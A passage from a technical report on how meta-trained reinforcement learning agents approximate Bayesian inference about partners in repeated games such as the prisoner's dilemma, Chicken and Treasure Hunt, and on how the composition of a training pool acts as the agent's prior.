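Training is more likely to fail when the agent must give up immediate reward to get information. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit with eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh never gives more than 1, but the amount identifies the good lever, so 0.3 means lever 3, for instance. The best policy is to pull the eleventh lever and then the lever it identifies.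 An ordinary recurrent agent struggled to learn this, but an agent with an added module, trained to predict the next observation and reward, succeeded.

Partners can pose the same problem. In the earlier pool, 50% of partners always defect, 48% play tit for tat and 2% defect for twenty rounds. Suppose this last group now copies the agent's previous move from round 21 onwards, so that they return to cooperation only if the agent cooperates first. By round 20, a partner that has always defected belongs to this group with probability 1/26. An agent that offers cooperation in round 20 loses 1 point in that round. If it then keeps up any cooperation it gets in return until the last round, the offer yields a net gain of about 2.1 points on average over 100 rounds. An agent that hasn't yet learned to do this, and defects in round 21 whatever happens, loses about 0.9 points on average by making the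 offer. Such offers therefore lower the score early in training, and the learning algorithm may make them rarer before the agent has had much chance to learn what to do after one.

### Behaviour and internal computation

The argument so far concerns only behaviour. Ortega and colleagues also expect the hidden state to track the quantities in a Bayesian calculation, which is a separate claim about the agent's internal structure. An agent could behave Bayes-optimally without that structure, for example by storing the entire history and looking up the right response.

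Mikulik and colleagues tested the structural claim by treating both agents as state machines, systems that move from one internal state to the next with each input and produce an output from each state. One machine simulates another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, the two move through matching states and give the same outputs. They trained a separate small network to do the translation and measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed.

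Translating the network's states into Bayesian states worked well, with small errors on both measures, but the reverse translation often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more information than it needs. For a Bayesian predicting coin tosses, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state, two heads and one tail. The network may represent them by two different states, since the training objective doesn't reward merging them, and then no translation can turn the one Bayesian state into both.

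The state errors were often just as low for untrained networks. A large random network tends to map each history to a different memory state, so a second network can learn to read the counts from that state even though the first has learned nothing. Being able to decode a belief from a network's memory is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses that belief, and the match in outputs is better evidence.

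Kuo and colleagues repeated the test on a wider set of problems, including some in which the hidden state changes over time. Ordinary recurrent agents could reach near-optimal policies without forming compact Bayesian beliefs, and adding a prediction module brought their internal states closer to those beliefs. The claim that trained agents behave like Bayes-optimal ones is therefore better supported than the claim that they represent Bayesian beliefs internally. This matters in unfamiliar situations, because two histories that should lead to the same belief may leave the network in different states. The network may have learned to respond to both states in the same way where training required it, but still respond to them differently in situations that training didn't cover.

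### Histories that training never reaches

The most serious objection applies even if all five premises hold. The training objective weights each history by how often it occurs, so two policies that differ only after histories that never occur have the same average return, and the objective does not favor either one. The log-loss proof has the same gap, because it determines the predictor's probabilities only for sequences the pool can produce. Predictions that follow an impossible sequence do not affect the average loss.

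In their 2019 report, Ortega and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that makes the best choice after any history. But they also note that when a combination of memory and input did not occur in training, the network's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

In the earlier pool, half the partners always defect and half play tit for tat. If a partner defects for twenty rounds and then cooperates, Bayes' rule gives no answer. The network still produces an action, because its weights turn whatever hidden state it is in into a choice, but training adjusted those weights for other histories. Of two networks with perfect training scores, one might respond to the cooperative move as it would in an episode with tit for tat, and cooperate, while the other might keep defecting, as it does with every partner that opened with a defection.

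Networks sometimes generalize well to histories they have never seen. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 steps, and the networks still tracked the exact solution at 30. Genewein and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 steps and tested on sequences of up to 4,096, where performance got worse but stayed reasonably good. However, these tests mostly extended familiar sequences, and a partner that reverses its behaviour is new in a different way. In Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, any sequence of coin tosses or payouts also had some chance of occurring, so their networks' close match to the Bayesian solution is weak evidence of how networks handle histories that the pool rules out.

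One possible remedy is to let partners make mistakes. If both types in the pool make the wrong move 1% of the time, every history has some probability, and the Bayes-optimal policy is defined for all of them. If the agent defects throughout, twenty defections followed by one cooperative move occur in about one episode in 240. The posterior probability of always defect is still 99%, so the agent should treat the cooperation as a mistake. Twenty defections followed by two cooperative moves occur in about one episode in 24,000, so 20,000 episodes, the length of Wang and colleagues' original bandit training, would contain fewer than one such history on average. Each further cooperative move makes the history another hundred times rarer. A partner that has really changed will produce a run of cooperative moves like this, which the network will almost never have seen in training.

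The agent's own policy also affects which histories come up. An agent that acts almost at random early in training will reach many situations that it later avoids. What it learned in those situations may not last, because it was playing badly at the time and later training no longer corrects it. If a designer wants training to determine how the agent responds when a long-time defector starts cooperating, the pool has to contain partners that do this, and the agent has to meet them often enough to learn from them.

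## How closely trained agents approximate inference about partners

Mikulik and colleagues tested networks that predicted coins and dice or played slot machines, and found them almost impossible to tell apart from exact Bayesian solutions. Researchers have also trained networks on partners, but most of these games are too complicated to solve exactly. The experiments can therefore show which of two agents does better, but rarely how far the better one is from optimal.

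### A network that only watches

One exception is a network that predicts other agents' moves without playing itself. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained this observer network on agents that moved around small grid worlds. In each training episode, the observer received some of one agent's past moves and predicted what that agent would do in a new grid. The paper already described the learned weights as a prior over agents and the network's summary of the current agent as a posterior.

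In the simplest test by Rabinowitz and colleagues, each agent had its own fixed probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right and stay). The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how predictable the agents in a population are. With α = 0.01, almost every agent keeps repeating one action. With α = 3, most agents mix their actions. After one observed action, the correct probability that the agent will repeat it is (α + 1)/(5α + 1), which is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. The researchers trained a separate observer on 1,000 agents from each population, and each observer's predictions approximated the exact posteriors.

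When each observer was then shown agents from other populations, its predictions got worse, in line with calculations for an exact Bayesian with the wrong prior. This is unusually direct evidence that the training pool acts as the prior, because the observers had the same design and differed only in the agents they had trained on. An observer trained on both populations learned to infer which one an agent came from. For example, if the two populations are equally common in training, two identical actions in a row should raise the probability that the agent came from the predictable population from 50% to 79%.

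In a later experiment, the observed agents were themselves trained neural networks of three designs. The observer had no labels for the designs but still learned to distinguish them. It also split agents of one design into two groups that explored by following walls in opposite directions, a division Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. A training pool can therefore contain types that its designer never listed.

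However, this task was easier than a player's, because the agents didn't react to the observer and it never had to give up reward to learn about them.

### An agent with an explicit belief

Zintgraf and colleagues adapted this approach for an agent that plays. Their design, MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), has three parts:

1. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the play so far and outputs a belief about the partner. The belief covers two sets of numbers: m, for whatever stays the same about the partner throughout the episode, and mₜ, for whatever changes from round to round. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number, so the belief includes how uncertain it is.
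2. The decoder takes values of m and mₜ drawn from the belief and predicts the partner's moves for the rest of the episode. During training, the full episode is on record, so the trainer can score these predictions.
3. The policy takes the state of the game and the belief's means and variances, and chooses the agent's action.

For each round, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to increase

E[ log P(partner's remaining moves | m, mₜ) ] − D_KL( current belief ‖ previous belief )

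The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalises changes in the belief, so the encoder should make a large change only if it improves the predictions enough. The previous belief thus serves as the prior for the next one, as in Bayes' rule. The belief starts every episode as the same standard bell curve. This only approximates Bayes' rule, partly because a bell curve has a single peak and can only roughly represent probabilities over distinct types.

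Reinforcement learning updates the policy but not the encoder, so only the prediction task shapes the belief. In RL², the plain recurrent design, the network must learn both what to remember about its partner and how to act on it from reward alone.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver gets 1 point if both swerve and loses 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. Over 13 rounds, the Bayes-optimal strategy earns 49, 33 or 25 points against the partners that wait for one, two or three swerves, or about 36 on average. A fixed plan with enough swerves for the most reluctant partner, driving straight only in rounds 5, 9 and 13, averages 28.

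Zintgraf and colleagues report that MeLIBA and RL² both learned the Bayes-optimal play quickly, while a policy that could not adapt failed. In MeLIBA's belief, m separated the three partners after one or two rounds, and mₜ tracked the number of swerves. A version without mₜ could not solve the game because its decoder could not represent a partner that counts. LIOM, an existing method that also lacks mₜ and gives its policy a random sample from the belief, did even worse.

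This match with the optimum doesn't show that a network will give up reward for information, because an agent can learn about its partner in this game without losing any reward. Even an agent that knew its partner's type in advance could earn no more than 49, 33 and 25 points, since it would still have to make the swerves that reveal the type.

### Treasure Hunt

Treasure Hunt is a harder game in which two players on a 10 × 10 grid collect coloured coins and take them to banks of the same colour. The agent gets 0.1 points for picking up a coin and 1 point for delivering it, and loses 1 point if it uses the wrong bank. Two of the three hand-coded partners each collect only one colour, and the third alternates between colours. A partner waits if there is no coin of its current colour, so the agent should work out which colour its partner is collecting and collect the others. The table gives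 average scores over three training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 ± 0.1 |
| MeLIBA without mₜ | 10.0 ± 0.2 |
| LIOM | 10.2 ± 0.05 |
| RL² | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| Average policy (cannot adapt) | 1.3 ± 0.9 |

Zintgraf and colleagues write that RL² outperformed the average policy, but also that it failed to outperform the "feed-forward policy", which appears to be the same baseline. The scores support the first statement. The exact optimum is unknown, but it is at least as high as the best agents' score, so RL² fell short of it by at least about 2.4 points.

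The three best agents all learned to predict their partner's moves, and the differences between them didn't matter here. Even the version without mₜ coped with the alternating partner. Zintgraf and colleagues think it did so because m could store both the partner's type and the colour of its last coin, which is enough to predict the next one. The advantage over RL² therefore seems to come more from training the network to predict its partner than from representing uncertainty carefully. Designers still add modules for predicting partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, gives a recurrent policy separately trained beliefs about its partner's location and future actions.

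### What the hidden state contains

RL² could have fallen short because it didn't infer its partner's type or because it didn't act on what it inferred. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this by using logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the partner's type from each agent's internal state. They fitted the classifier on 80 episodes per trained model and tested it on 20 more. It identified the type accurately from MeLIBA's belief but only to some extent from RL²'s hidden state, though its accuracy with RL² improved as the episode went on. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that RL² may not have learned to use the information it had.

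Kuo and colleagues saw a similar failure in the eleven-lever bandit from the previous section. The ordinary recurrent agent learned to pull the informative lever first but didn't consistently pull the lever it indicated. They also tested agents on a problem with two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100 points) and the other a treasure (10 points). The tiger could move, and the agent could give up 1 point for a noisy clue. The agents trained with clues that were right 70% of the time and were then tested with clues that were right 80% of the time. In the test, an agent with a prediction module lost about 16 points on average and the ordinary one about 26. However, the ordinary agent had apparently not reached the optimum in training either, so differences in generalization may not explain the whole gap.

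Some ordinary recurrent agents learn about their partners and use what they learn. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained one on Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players cook and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served, with six possible speeds for each job, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. In tests with partners whose speeds came from a different but overlapping list, it did better than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. Linear classifiers could not recover a partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as play went on.

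When the agent couldn't control its partner's job, its hidden state contained much less information about the partner's speeds, less even than that of the agent trained with one partner. This makes sense if reward is the only training signal, because knowing a partner's speeds helps little if the agent can't assign the jobs. The agent's behaviour could still be Bayes-optimal, since that doesn't require tracking differences that never affect its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has settled on defecting has no reason to distinguish two kinds of persistent defector unless one of them might start cooperating.

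### Testing whether beliefs are consistent

Another approach is to check whether an agent's behaviour has the properties that any Bayesian agent's behaviour must have. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, did this for transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained them to predict the best action from a record of play. In theory, with enough data and an expressive enough network, this training produces a posterior sampler, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it.

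The first property is that equivalent evidence should lead to the same behaviour. If a slot machine's odds are fixed, the order of its payouts is irrelevant, so shuffling the record shouldn't change the agent's probability of taking each action.

The second is that an agent's beliefs shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In the four-type pool from the first section, tit for tat starts at 30%. A cooperative first move has a 60% probability and raises this to 50%, while a defection lowers it to 0%. The expected value after the move is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before. In a posterior sampler, this also holds for the probability of each action.

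On three kinds of bandit problem, Chen and colleagues found that the transformers consistently violated the first property. The second test requires reward predictions, and two variants that also predicted rewards violated both properties. These violations occurred even when the transformers performed about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard posterior-sampling algorithm. Agents can therefore perform well on average without updating as a Bayesian would. But the tests don't measure how much the inconsistency reduces performance, and the reduction seems to have been small in these problems.

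The tests would need changes for partners that react to the agent, because a partner's defection means something different after the agent has defected than after it has cooperated. For the five-number partners in Weis and colleagues' pool, for example, one could compare histories that agree on the eight counts described earlier and on the latest outcome. Such tests would also be useful for language models. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the Bayesian view to model a language-model agent as keeping a posterior over its opponents' types. But Chen and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models, including GPT-4, failed a test of the second property.

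### When the pool has too few partners

In both of Zintgraf and colleagues' games, the agents faced the same three hand-coded partners in training and in testing. How an agent treats an unfamiliar partner may depend on how many different partners it trained with.

Most research on this question trains transformers on prediction problems without partners. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) credits Raventós and colleagues (2023) with showing that a transformer trained on too few tasks only memorises them, and that it learns to handle new ones once the number of training tasks passes a threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found this shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it tested, including linear regression and a task with balls and urns.

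A network that has memorised its training tasks can still perform Bayesian inference by applying Bayes' rule to those tasks. Suppose a pool contains two partners in equal shares, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. A new partner then cooperates in 11 of the first 20 rounds. A network that has memorised the two partners should assign about 90% probability to the less cooperative one, and predict cooperation in the next round with probability 27%. A network with a prior that makes all cooperation rates equally likely should predict 55%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the first network's prior is too narrow for this partner, although it would give better predictions for the two training partners.

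The length of training can also affect which prior a network ends up with. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* reports that, with enough tasks, a general solution emerges first and later gives way to one specialised to the training tasks, and that this takes longer as the number of tasks grows. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly reports that more diverse data slows memorising but has little effect on how quickly the general solution forms, and that which solution the network ends up with can also depend on its capacity. If this carries over to partners, two agents trained on the same pool could have different implied priors because one trained for longer.

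A more diverse pool may also make an agent less accurate with the partners it trained on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two kinds of learner. Both did better on new tasks when the training tasks were more diverse, but one became less accurate on the tasks it had trained on.

### How a small shortfall can hide a large loss

An agent's average return says little about how it plays against rare partner types. Let d be the shortfall, meaning the Bayes-optimal policy's average return minus the agent's, and let e be the probability of meeting a rare type. Compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, the agent loses L points against the rare type and gains G points on average against all the others. Then

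d = e × L − (1 − e) × G, so L = [ d + (1 − e) × G ] ÷ e

If the agent does as well as the Bayes-optimal policy against all types but one, its loss against that type is d/e, where d is its average shortfall across the pool and e is the type's share of the pool. An average shortfall of 0.5 points can therefore come from a loss of 50 points against a type that makes up 1% of the pool.

Suppose 50% of partners always defect, 49% play tit for tat, and 1% defect for 48 rounds and then start tit for tat with a cooperative move. When a partner of this last type cooperates in round 49, the Bayes-optimal agent cooperates from round 50 until the last round and earns 52 points from round 49 onwards. An agent that plays the same way but keeps defecting after round 49 earns only 2 points over the same rounds. It does equally well against the other partners, because they never produce this history, so its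 average return is 49.02 instead of 49.52.

A designer could easily miss this difference. Returns in this pool range from 0 to 100 depending on the partner, so an average over 10,000 test episodes has a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the shortfall. Training will also probably leave such errors in place, because fixing a 50-point mistake against 1% of partners improves the training objective only as much as gaining half a point against every partner.

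The loss against one type is larger than d/e if the agent does better than the Bayes-optimal policy against other types. Suppose 98% of partners always defect and 2% play grim trigger. In a 100-round game, the Bayes-optimal policy opens with cooperation and averages 1.04 points per game, while an agent that always defects averages 0.04. The shortfall is 1 point, so d/e is 50, but the agent loses 99 points against grim trigger. Its 1-point gain against every other partner partly offsets that loss in the average. If only 1% of partners play grim trigger, the two policies have the same average and are both Bayes-optimal, although opening with cooperation earns 101 points against a grim trigger partner and always defecting earns 2.

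The same problem affects published scores. RL²'s 2.4-point gap in Treasure Hunt could come from losing 2.4 points with each of the three partners or, if the partners were equally common, from losing 7.2 points with one and none with the others.

An agent that never responds to a reformed partner behaves as if its prior gave such partners a probability of zero, even if they made up 1% of its training pool. To find an error like this, a designer needs to test the agent against each partner type separately.

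## How the training pool becomes the prior

Training an agent against many partners requires deciding which partners to include and how often to draw each one. Zintgraf and colleagues explicitly treat this as choosing a prior. They define a distribution over partners' policies and draw partners from it independently during meta-training. Designers who think only about the pool still give the agent a prior, because they have to draw partners at some frequency, even if it is the same for every partner. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) argue in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that an agent that must cooperate with strangers needs both a diverse pool and a distribution over it, and that designers often neglect the distribution.

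### A pool of learners and random partners

The training pool that Weis and colleagues built for the 100-round prisoner's dilemma looks neutral. Its learning agents spend half their episodes with each other and half with the five-number partners described earlier, which are called memory-one partners because they remember only the previous round. The trainer draws each of the five cooperation probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1.

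Weis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on this pool with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes moves more likely if they led to a higher return than the network predicted. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), their own method, trains the network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, PPI simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts the agent's choice slightly towards the better action.

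Agents learned to cooperate when trained with the mixed pool, but learned mutual defection when they were given labels for their partners or trained without memory-one partners. Both algorithms produced these results in runs from 10 random starting points. The label gave an agent the five probabilities of a memory-one partner, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner.

Both agents ended up worse off with labels than without them. Inference alone doesn't explain this. Against a fixed pool, a label can't lower the best score an agent could achieve, because the agent could ignore it. The explanation must therefore involve how the two learners change each other.

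### Extortion as a route to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain that memory-one partners differ so much that an agent has to learn how its current partner responds and settle on the best reply within the episode. A PPI agent trained only on memory-one partners did this quickly against several test strategies.

Another player can exploit an agent that adapts this way. Extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, makes cooperation the partner's best reply but leaves the extortioner with most of the gain. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns about 0.43 points per round, while the extortioner earns 1.29. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing. An agent that looks for its best reply will therefore cooperate, even though it earns only a third of what the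 extortioner earns.

To test this step, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort. It earned about 1.25 points per round with A2C, more than mutual cooperation yields, and about 0.9 with PPI.

Two extortioners can't both succeed. If both follow the 5/7 rule, they will eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so each would do better by giving in to the other. When Weis and colleagues trained two PPI extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then across episodes as their weights changed.

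In the mixed pool, memory-one partners keep the agents adaptive, which makes them worth extorting, and games between learners turn extortion into cooperation. Without the memory-one partners, the agents have little reason to learn to adapt. Labeling partners by type probably has a similar effect, because an agent can then use a separate policy for learners, and that policy is never trained against memory-one partners.

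A2C was less reliable in the experiment with two extortioners. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. It did not happen in the mixed pool. The memory-one partners there may help by continuing to reward adaptation, but no experiment tested this.

The explanation comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025). They trained agents whose memory covered 20 consecutive games of 10 rounds each. Three quarters of the agents' partners were "naive" learners, which remembered only the current game but updated their weights after each one. The agents learned to extort the naive learners and to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed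 the naive learners, cooperation failed. A mathematical version of the game gave the same result. It also showed that when the pool includes naive learners, mutual unconditional defection is not a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither player gains by changing alone). A player that always defects can gain by sometimes rewarding a naive learner's cooperation, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more.

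The two pools give the agent very different priors about whether a partner will change its policy. Most partners in the earlier pool changed their policy during the interaction, and they could switch from defecting to cooperating if the agent made cooperation more rewarding for them. In the later pool, only the other learners can change in this way, because the memory-one partners never change their rule.

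### What a uniform draw assumes

Weis and colleagues don't analyse their pool as a prior, so the calculations below are this report's own. They use the paper's rule for drawing memory-one partners.

Drawing every probability uniformly builds an assumption into the prior, because it makes some kinds of partner extremely rare. Suppose a partner counts as close to tit for tat if all five of its probabilities are within 0.1 of tit for tat's. It must then cooperate with probability at least 0.9 in the first round and after the agent cooperates, and at most 0.1 after the agent defects. The chance of drawing such a partner is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Partners close to always defect or grim trigger are just as rare. PPI training ran for 30 phases of 20,000 games, so if half of those games were against memory-one partners, about three of the 300,000 partners were close to tit for tat.

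The average partner also gives the agent no reason to cooperate, because it cooperates with probability one half whatever happened in the previous round. Over 100 rounds against these partners, an agent that always defects therefore averages 100 points, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

Some individual partners do reward cooperation. If the agent always makes the same move, and the partner cooperates with probability a after cooperating and b after defecting, then in the long run the partner cooperates in a fraction b/(1 − a + b) of rounds. This fraction is f if the agent always cooperates and g if it always defects, and the two depend on different pairs of the five numbers. Always cooperating earns 2f − 1 points per round and always defecting earns 2g, so always cooperating is better only if f exceeds g by more than one half. Integrating over the uniform draws shows that this holds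 for about 7% of partners.

An ideal agent with this prior therefore needs evidence from its current partner before it settles on cooperation. Because the trainer draws the five numbers independently, learning one of them doesn't help the agent predict the others. Suppose the agent and its partner have both defected for 20 rounds. Having seen how the partner responds to mutual defection, the agent now gives the partner only a 1 in 21 chance of cooperating in round 21. But it has learned nothing about how the partner responds to cooperation, so if it cooperates in round 21, it should still expect the partner to cooperate in round 22 with probability one half.

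Under this prior, cooperating in round 21 loses the agent 1 point but raises its expected score over the next two rounds by about 1.25 points, even if it goes straight back to defecting. An ideal agent would have tried cooperating well before round 20. With a prior of equal shares of always defect and tit for tat, the same 20 defections would have made the agent certain that cooperation was pointless. The difference comes entirely from how a partner's behaviour in one situation relates to its behaviour in another within each pool.

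The agent adapts much more slowly to a change in its partner when it already has evidence about the relevant situation. Suppose a partner has defected after each of ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The agent's estimate that it will cooperate after the next such round is 1/12. If the partner now changes and always cooperates after mutual cooperation, the estimate will return to one half only after ten cooperative replies. Under this prior, a partner never changes its memory-one rule, so old evidence counts as much as new evidence. If the prior included a rate at which partners switch rules, the agent could give more weight to recent moves.

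### A prior that moves during training

The earlier argument for Bayes-optimal training required a fixed pool, but half the partners in this one keep learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that researchers often treat other agents as part of the environment, which is correct if those agents are frozen but not if all the agents are learning at once.

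Suppose that the agent cooperates for five rounds and that, at the start of training, learners cooperate with probability 1/2 in every round. A learner then cooperates in all five rounds with probability 1/32. A memory-one partner does so with probability 1/10. This is 1/2 for the first move times 1/5 for four cooperative replies to mutual cooperation (the average of a⁴ when a is uniform). Since the two kinds of partner are equally common, a partner who cooperates in all five rounds is a learner with probability 24%. If learners always cooperate with one another by the end of training, that probability rises to 91%, even though the memory-one half of the pool has not changed.

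This drift affects the two algorithms differently. A2C learns from current games, so the influence of earlier partners can fade as the network's weights change. PPI retrains its network from scratch in every phase on all the games collected so far, plus 200,000 initial games between pairs of random memory-one players. By the last phase, it trains on 780,000 games, of which about 26% are the initial games and fewer than 3% come from the phase just before. The network's predictions therefore reflect an average over the whole course of training, including partners that no longer exist.

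This may affect how an agent treats a partner that reforms. Before training had converged, Weis and colleagues saw learners try to extort each other at the beginning of an episode and then cooperate more. Such partners become rare once learners cooperate from the start, but PPI, unlike A2C, keeps the old games in its training data. If this matters, PPI agents should resume cooperation with a reformed partner sooner than A2C agents do.

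### Other pools as priors

In pure self-play, the agent's only partner is a copy of itself, so at any moment the prior puts all its probability on one type. The agent may learn to play well with this partner, but it gets no practice in telling partners apart. Weis and colleagues ran a version of their experiment without memory-one partners that was close to pure self-play, although its two learners had separate weights.

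Designers can widen the pool by adding checkpoints, which are copies of learning agents saved at different points in training. The prior then depends on when they save the copies. If a designer saves each agent early, halfway and at the end, and the trainer draws the copies equally often, one third of the prior goes to beginners. Independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma often end up defecting, so a pool of their checkpoints could consist mainly of random players and defectors. It would also contain no partner that switches from random play to defection during an episode, because each checkpoint has fixed weights, even though the original agents changed during training.

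When the designer lists the partner types in advance, the prior depends on how finely the list divides them. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines 43 bots with another learning agent, much like the design of Weis and colleagues. If the trainer draws the bots equally often, each gets 1/43 of the bots' share, so a strategy that appears in two slightly different versions gets twice the weight. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by grouping strategies into clusters and drawing a cluster for each episode. But the method also adjusts how often each cluster comes up during training, which changes the prior again.

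Partners trained to imitate recorded human play reproduce the frequencies in the recordings, including any bias in who took part. They can also introduce types that no human plays. Suppose half the people in a dataset always cooperate and half always defect. A single memoryless imitator trained on all of them will cooperate with probability one half in every round. An agent trained with this imitator never meets either real type, and learns that a partner's earlier moves don't help predict its next one. Training one imitator per person, or an imitator with memory, would avoid this.

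Some designers give more weight to hard partners. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) warns that an agent trained on equally weighted partners may exploit the easy ones, which bring high returns, and neglect the hard ones. Its method therefore samples hard partners more often. Villin and colleagues go further and train the agent against the worst possible prior over the pool. The resulting policy does at least as well under any other mixture of the same partners as it does under that prior.

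Both methods were designed for tasks in which the players largely share a goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's best possible return is lowest with a partner that always defects, and an agent trained only for that partner would learn to defect. Villin and colleagues also consider a version based on regret, the difference between the agent's return and the best possible return with that partner. Suppose the pool contains always defect and grim trigger, and the game lasts 100 rounds. Opening with cooperation has a regret of 1 point against always defect, while opening with defection has a regret of 99 points against grim trigger. The worst-case prior for regret is then 99% always defect and 1% grim trigger, and the agent with the lowest worst-case regret opens with cooperation 99% of the time.

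### Does the exact mix matter?

One could object that an agent mainly needs to meet a wide range of partners, and that their exact frequencies matter little because evidence soon outweighs the prior. Weis and colleagues describe their result in terms of diversity, and some theory supports this view. Under the earlier bound on log loss, halving a type's share from 2% to 1% raises the maximum extra loss from not knowing the type by only 0.7 over a whole episode, but there is no bound for a type missing from the pool. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) likewise assumes, in its theorems about learning the distribution of types, that the list includes every type that can occur. The guarantee in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* requires only that some partner in the pool be close to the human.

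This is a good argument about prediction when evidence arrives regardless of what the agent does, but it is weaker when the agent has to take a risk to get the evidence. In the earlier example, an agent that has seen one cooperative move could test its partner by defecting in round 2. The table compares two pools that contain the same four types.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Average gain from the test |
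|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | −18 points |
| Less grim trigger | 40% | 10% | 45% | 5% | +7 points |

With the original pool as its prior, the agent does best not to test its partner, so it never finds out which of the three cooperative types it has met. It therefore never gets the evidence that could correct the prior.

An experiment with an explicit planner suggests that priors can matter even when the agent identifies its partner. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) compared ten ways of assigning a prior to the same ten types in 78 two-player games. The true type was always among the ten, and the planner often identified it after 3 to 5 rounds. The choice of prior still often had a significant effect on long-term payoffs, because it changed the planner's opening moves and therefore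 how the other player responded later. Planning somewhat further ahead sometimes increased this effect, but planning far enough ahead reduced it. The priors differed a lot (one gave half the types a probability of 0.0001 each), so the results are weaker evidence about small changes in the frequency of types.

Results from trained agents are consistent with this. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) trained a single policy to play zero-sum games, with the mixture of opponents as an input. When given the true mixture, the policy came close to the exact best response for a wide range of mixtures of the same opponents. Villin and colleagues found that agents trained on their worst-case distribution over partners were more robust than those trained on the same pool with equal weights, including in a cooking game.

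The experiments by Weis and colleagues can't settle how much the mix matters for cooperation, since they tested only two shares of memory-one partners, 50% and 0%. Going to 0% also removes nearly all the diversity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of frequency and range. For PPI, going to 0% also changed the initial training data from games between memory-one players to random moves. That change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because A2C had no such initial data and failed in the same way. The version with labels kept the partners and their frequencies the same, and it shows that a diverse pool isn't enough for cooperation if the agents don't have to infer whom they are playing.

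Meulemans and colleagues vary the probability of drawing a naive learner as a training partner. At 100%, their agents learned to extort; at 75%, they also learned to cooperate with each other; and at 0%, they defected. The two extremes again remove a whole kind of partner, so these results don't show what share of naive learners cooperation requires. Running the same training at several intermediate shares would help. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) already makes a similar ratio an explicit setting, such as one part self-play to three parts play with partners the agent coordinates badly with.

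Another test would keep the 50% share and the full range of memory-one partners but change how the trainer draws the five numbers. It could use a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which also covers everything between 0 and 1 but favours values near the ends. About 1 in 2,800 memory-one partners would then be close to tit for tat, instead of 1 in 100,000. Both pools allow exactly the same partners, so if agents trained on the two pools treated the same partners differently, the cause would be how often each kind of partner appeared in training.

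## Partners that change during the interaction

Most of the partners described so far keep one simple rule for a whole episode. An agent trained only on such partners has a prior that assigns zero probability to a partner dropping its rule halfway through. But a partner's moves can change for several reasons, not all of which involve a new rule.

### Reacting, switching and being replaced

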